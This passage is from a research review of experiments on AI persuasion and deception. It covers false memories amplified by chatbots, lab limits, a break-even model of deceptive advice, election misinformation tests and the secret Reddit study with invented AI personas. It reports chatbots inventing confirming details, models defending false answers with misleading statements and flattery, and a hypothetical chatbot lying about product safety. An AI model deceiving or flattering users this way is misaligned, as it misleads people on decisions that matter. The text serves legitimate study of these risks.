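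The closest evidence comes from research on false memories, or memories of things that didn't happen. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it, five of which were misleading. One misleading question was whether there was a security camera where the robbers had parked their car, although they had come on foot.

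The first group answered the questions on a form. The second answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script. The third answered them from a chatbot that used an LLM to respond to each answer. If someone said yes to the question about the camera, this chatbot told them they were correct, added invented details about what the camera had probably recorded, and praised their attention. The fourth group was a control that saw no misleading questions. Everyone then took a memory test, and took it again a week later. The table shows the average number of false memories out of five.

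| Group | Right away | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Chatbot that confirmed answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

Chan and colleagues emphasize that the number of false memories in the last group stayed the same. But it nearly doubled in the control group, presumably because people forgot details and guessed. The difference between the two groups, which can be attributed to the chatbot, therefore fell by about a third within a week, from 1.28 false memories to 0.82.

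The comparison with the scripted chatbot is more relevant to explanations, because both chatbots asked the same questions but only one confirmed the false answers. The difference between the two groups was 0.48 at first and 0.42 a week later, so the effect of the confirmation hardly faded. But with about 50 people per group, the second figure is less than two standard errors from zero. People who had talked to the confirming chatbot also remained more confident in their false memories than the control group.

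Chan and colleagues didn't include a chatbot that confirmed only correct answers, so they couldn't compare how long true and false additions to memory last. The false memories were also about details of a video that participants had no reason to look up or discuss.

Later studies of this kind don't fill the gap. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, had 180 people read an article and found that a misleading chatbot produced more false memories of it than a misleading summary did. They tested only immediate recall, according to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a police incident on one day and the AI-generated report on a second day, so the delay came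 before the misinformation rather than after it.

Without direct evidence, we can only reason from what makes a change of belief last. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suggest that their effects lasted because people had thought the arguments through. Psychologists associate this with more durable persuasion than reacting to a speaker's tone or status. If that explanation is right, a detailed false argument should have equally lasting effects when people think about it just as hard. Later, though, people will tend to come across more support for a true belief, and may run into facts that contradict a false one. Liu and colleagues mention exposure to contradictory information as one reason their chatbots' effects might fade. False beliefs about well-covered subjects, such as vaccines or the moon landings, should therefore fade faster than true ones, but a false belief that nobody around the person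 ever checks could last just as long.

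## How far the laboratory results carry over to ordinary use

Participants in these experiments spent a few minutes with an AI that was often wrong on purpose, on questions chosen by researchers. Ordinary users choose their own questions, mostly get honest answers, and may use the same chatbot for years. These differences can affect how much an AI persuades people overall, how deceptive explanations compare with honest ones, or both. If people in experiments are easier to persuade of anything, for example, every measured effect will be too large for ordinary use, but the comparison between deception and honesty may still be about right.

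### The conditions of the experiments

In the headline experiment and the quizzes, about half of the AI's advice was false. Real chatbots are right more often, so people who have often seen a chatbot be right probably follow it more readily than participants did. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, a good track record made the AI more persuasive when people got feedback.

A good record might also help deceptive explanations more than honest ones, because people who trust a chatbot have less reason to look for mistakes. Jones and colleagues tested this in their first experiment. Measured by changes in confidence, the truth advantage was about 14 points larger after a half-right record than after a perfect one, which fits the idea, but the difference was far from significant (*p* = .30). Contrary to the idea, the advantage was smaller after an always-wrong record than after a perfect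 one.

Participants also knew that the AI might be wrong. A warning probably makes people more careful, but perhaps not by much. When Costello, Pennycook and Rand told believers in conspiracy theories that the AI would try to change their minds, belief fell almost as much as it did without the warning, but that AI argued honestly. None of the experiments tested whether a warning reduces the effect of deceptive explanations more than that of honest ones.

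The experiments removed the most obvious protection against deceptive explanations, which is looking things up. Liu and colleagues warned that they would exclude any quiz taker who used a search engine or another AI. Jones and colleagues excluded 25 of almost 1,200 people for consulting outside sources. Searching will usually confirm a true claim and often expose a false one, so banning it favors deceptive explanations.

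How much ordinary use favors deceptive explanations depends on how often people check them, and none of these experiments measured that outside the laboratory. The laboratory results are not encouraging. Many participants in the study by Spillner and colleagues barely read the explanations, and the Wikipedia passages in the study by Si and colleagues did little to correct a wrong explanation.

Participants also had little at stake in their answers. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for accuracy, and think this may have left them less motivated to resist persuasion. Liu and colleagues did pay a bonus, but point out that changing one's mind about a quiz question has hardly any social consequences. The experiments therefore probably overstate how easily people give up beliefs that matter to them.

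Higher stakes might also favor the truth, by making people think harder. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on a questionnaire measuring that trait. People who rated themselves as experts in the subject weren't harder to persuade. But the analysis doesn't show whether people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted false arguments more than true ones.

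The choice of questions strongly affected how much the AI persuaded people. Jones and colleagues wrote questions that people would often get wrong and feel unsure about, and the AI always disagreed with the participant in the last chat. Confidence moved by as much as 48 points, compared with 5 to 15 points in typical studies of AI persuasion. In the first four chats of the third experiment, the AI disagreed with people only half the time, and the average shift without feedback was 23 points.

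Real chatbots don't contradict their users every time, so the smaller figure is more realistic. Because people mostly ask chatbots about things they don't know, the rough parity between true and false arguments among uncertain people is a better guide to those questions than the advantage true arguments had among confident people.

### The texts, the participants and the models

Danry and colleagues used 56 of the 400 explanations GPT-3 wrote for the headlines. They wanted to see what deceptive explanations do "even when at their best", and they argue that someone running a misinformation campaign would also pick the best texts. The experiment is therefore a reasonable model of a campaign but a poor model of a chatbot's mistakes, which nobody filters. In the study by Si and colleagues, the wrong fact-checks often contradicted themselves, and the correct explanations had a larger effect than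 the wrong ones.

Filtering can also help persuaders who defend wrong answers more than those who defend right ones. Khan and colleagues found this when they had lone persuaders use the most convincing of several drafts, although the judge in that test was another LLM.

Most participants were Americans who were either students or regular users of websites for paid studies. It is unclear which way this biases the results, because paid participants may read an explanation more carefully than they would at home, or click through it to get their money. Jones and colleagues found that people who received feedback adjusted their trust in the AI in both kinds of sample, but they tested people without feedback only among students at one university. None of these experiments was designed to compare deceptive with honest explanations in different populations.

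The models go out of date faster than any other part of the experiments. Most of the models used as persuaders ranged from GPT-3 to GPT-5, and stronger ones are now in use. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, three newer models changed beliefs more than GPT-4o did, both when arguing for the theories and when arguing against them, so the average gap between the two effects stayed close to zero.

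There are some hints that stronger models could shrink the truth advantage. GPT-4.5 sometimes abandoned the false answer it was supposed to defend, and GPT-5 never did. In chats about the same questions, GPT-5 made misleading statements in 84 percent of its arguments for false answers, compared with 66 percent for GPT-4.5. It also flattered people in 8 percent of chats, compared with 40 percent for GPT-4.5, even though Jones and colleagues found that flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success. But a newer model may refuse to deceive, as GPT-5.2 mostly did.

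### How much deception leaves people worse off

The share of false advice matters most for whether a chatbot helps or harms its users overall. Suppose that honest advice raises accuracy by *g* points, deceptive advice lowers it by *l* points, and a share *q* of the advice is deceptive. The average change in accuracy is then

(1 − *q*)*g* − *ql*

This is zero when *q* = *g*/(*g* + *l*). In the quiz with Claude, *g* was 12.2 and *l* was 15.1, so the break-even share is

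12.2 / (12.2 + 15.1) = 12.2 / 27.3 ≈ 0.45

People would do worse with an adviser like Claude than on their own only if more than about 45 percent of its advice were deceptive. If 10 percent were deceptive, they would still gain 9.5 points on average.

The break-even share of 45 percent is rough. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from about 33 to 57 percent. The accuracy scores of everyone who chatted may also have been three points too low, in which case the break-even share would be 56 percent.

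It also depends on several assumptions, and the table shows what happens when they change.

| Situation | Gain from honest advice | Loss from deceptive advice | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz with Claude | 12.2 | 15.1 | 45% |
| Quiz with DeepSeek | 8.3 | 17.5 | 32% |
| Quiz takers always follow the advice | 29.8 | 70.2 | 30% |
| Claude deceives on questions that matter five times as much | 12.2 | 75.5 (weighted) | 14% |
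| People always follow the advice, but would otherwise be right 95% of the time | 5 | 95 | 5% |

How much people trust a chatbot can depend on how often its advice is false. If it is nearly always right, people may stop thinking for themselves and adopt its answers. For people who would get 70.2 percent right alone, honest advice then adds 29.8 points and deceptive advice subtracts 70.2. Blind trust helps them only if the chatbot is wrong less often than they are, so the break-even share of false advice is their own error rate, 29.8 percent. If people instead learn to recognize the false advice, the loss shrinks and the break-even share rises.

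The calculation also gives every question equal weight. A chatbot that is honest about trivia but deceptive about medicines can do net harm at a much lower rate of deception than the calculation suggests.

In the last row, people have a different alternative to the chatbot. Quiz takers could rely only on memory because they weren't allowed to search. Someone who would otherwise read the election office's website has little to gain from using a chatbot and a lot to lose.

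Finally, an average over all questions can hide the harm done by a targeted lie. Suppose a company has its chatbot deceive people on one question in a hundred, about the safety of a product it sells. Based on the quiz's figures, users would still gain 11.9 points on average across their questions. But if a million people asked about the product, about 150,000 more would end up with the wrong answer than if they had never asked.

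### How often chatbots mislead in practice

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them, according to a Pew survey cited in McQue's (2026) NPR story, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The story appeared the day before the US midterm elections. By then, several groups had been testing how chatbots answer voters' questions.

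Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) give the most detailed figures, in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. The nonprofit and its founder commissioned a test of seven services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini, with questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In October, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote stated a wrong or outdated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1 percent of answers contained a clear factual error.

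About a third of Claude's answers about voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic told NPR that part of the test used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the web interface.

Other tests found higher error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a September study in which nearly a third of answers about voting were incomplete or outdated. *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides that found error rates of up to 48 percent. The rate depends on what the testers ask and what they count as an error.

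If advice had the same effects as in the Claude quiz, an adviser that is wrong 13.9 percent of the time would still raise accuracy by 8.4 points, and one that is wrong a third of the time would raise it by about three. With DeepSeek's effects, the second adviser would lower accuracy slightly. A voter who believes everything the adviser says, but would otherwise have found the right answer 95 percent of the time, would be right less often with either adviser.

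These are only illustrations, because the election tests recorded what chatbots wrote without measuring what voters believed. The errors were also unintended. Nobody had told the chatbots to persuade anyone, and a wrong registration deadline is closer to an unexplained verdict than to an argument.

Users could check the answers against their citations, which averaged about ten per answer, but the test didn't cover whether anyone would open them. Checking would have been harder for Spanish speakers, because only 15 percent of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish.

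### The Reddit experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were taking part. The researchers had AI-run accounts post on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They can award a "delta" to a reply that makes them reconsider.

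The researchers summarized their method and results in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each post, LLMs such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 16 replies, another model picked the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner. These replies earned deltas 17 percent of the time. The rate was 18 percent when the models also had guesses about the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits, and 9 percent for a model trained to imitate successful replies from the forum. Human replies earned deltas about 3 percent of the time.

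So LLMs can also persuade unpaid people outside a laboratory. Their lead over humans is harder to interpret. The human figure covers every direct reply, however hasty, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers also dropped more than half of the 1,061 posts because they later disappeared from the forum, which could have distorted the rates if the replies affected which posts disappeared. Everyone who posts there has asked for counterarguments, so they may be unusually willing to reconsider.

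The Reddit experiment can't show whether deception persuades more than honesty, since most of the topics were matters of opinion. The accounts did lie about who was writing. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a trauma counselor, a survivor of sexual assault and a Black critic of the Black Lives Matter movement among the invented identities. The researchers' summary doesn't compare replies with and without such identities, so how much they helped is unknown.

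The accounts posted 1,783 comments in total, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. When the experiment became public in April 2025, critics objected mainly that nobody had consented to it. The university's ethics committee had approved the study. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by this approval but gave the principal investigator a warning.

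Reddit's chief lawyer called the secret AI study of Reddit users an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and considered legal action, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reported that he also said it broke the site's rules. The university announced that the researchers would not publish the results and that its committee would review such studies more strictly, in coordination with the online communities involved.

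The researchers had a serious reason for secrecy. They point out in their summary that paid participants know someone is observing them, which may change how they respond. But the people on the forum hadn't agreed to take part in any research, and some were discussing painful subjects with an invented person.

### Consent and debriefing

Any realistic experiment on deception conflicts with informed consent, because people can't agree to be deceived by an AI unless they expect it, and expecting it changes how they behave.

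Laboratory researchers usually compromise on how much they tell participants. Jones and colleagues said in their consent form that the study involved some deception and that participants would get a full explanation at the end. Danry and colleagues disclosed less, telling participants only that MIT researchers would ask about their attitudes toward information and AI systems. MIT's ethics committee classed the study as a "benign behavioral intervention", a category exempt from full review.

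The risk of harm to participants also limits which subjects researchers can test. Someone who leaves a study with a false belief about a medicine could get hurt, which is much less likely with a false belief about Luther's first name. Ethics committees therefore have the most reason to object to experiments on the subjects where deception matters most.

Debriefing, in which researchers reveal the deception afterward and correct the false claims, is supposed to prevent lasting harm. How well it can do so depends on how specific the correction is. Danry and colleagues told participants that "some of the feedback from the AI system was simply deceptive", a message that didn't identify the false items. Someone who had read 20 explanations, about ten of them deceptive, would still have had to work out which ones to disbelieve. Jones and colleagues gave participants a list of all the questions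 with the correct answers. Costello and colleagues went furthest, using a second AI to rebut the first one's claims, and were the only group of the three to measure whether the correction worked.

Debriefing works best when researchers know who saw what. The Zurich researchers planned to inform the forum after the experiment, but they couldn't have reached everyone who had only read the AI's comments and left.

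Danry and colleagues acknowledge that publishing their findings could help someone write more convincing misinformation, but they argue that knowing about the danger early does more good.

They suggest using mock social media sites or news aggregators to make the experiments more realistic. Researchers could also recruit volunteers to use a chatbot for a few months, after telling them that it will occasionally give a false answer on a harmless subject and correct it a day later. The volunteers could look things up as usual, and researchers would randomly select which questions got a deceptive explanation. If one answer in 50 were false, someone who asked ten questions a day would get a false answer about every five days. Despite the warning, many volunteers might stop looking for false answers after a few weeks of good ones.
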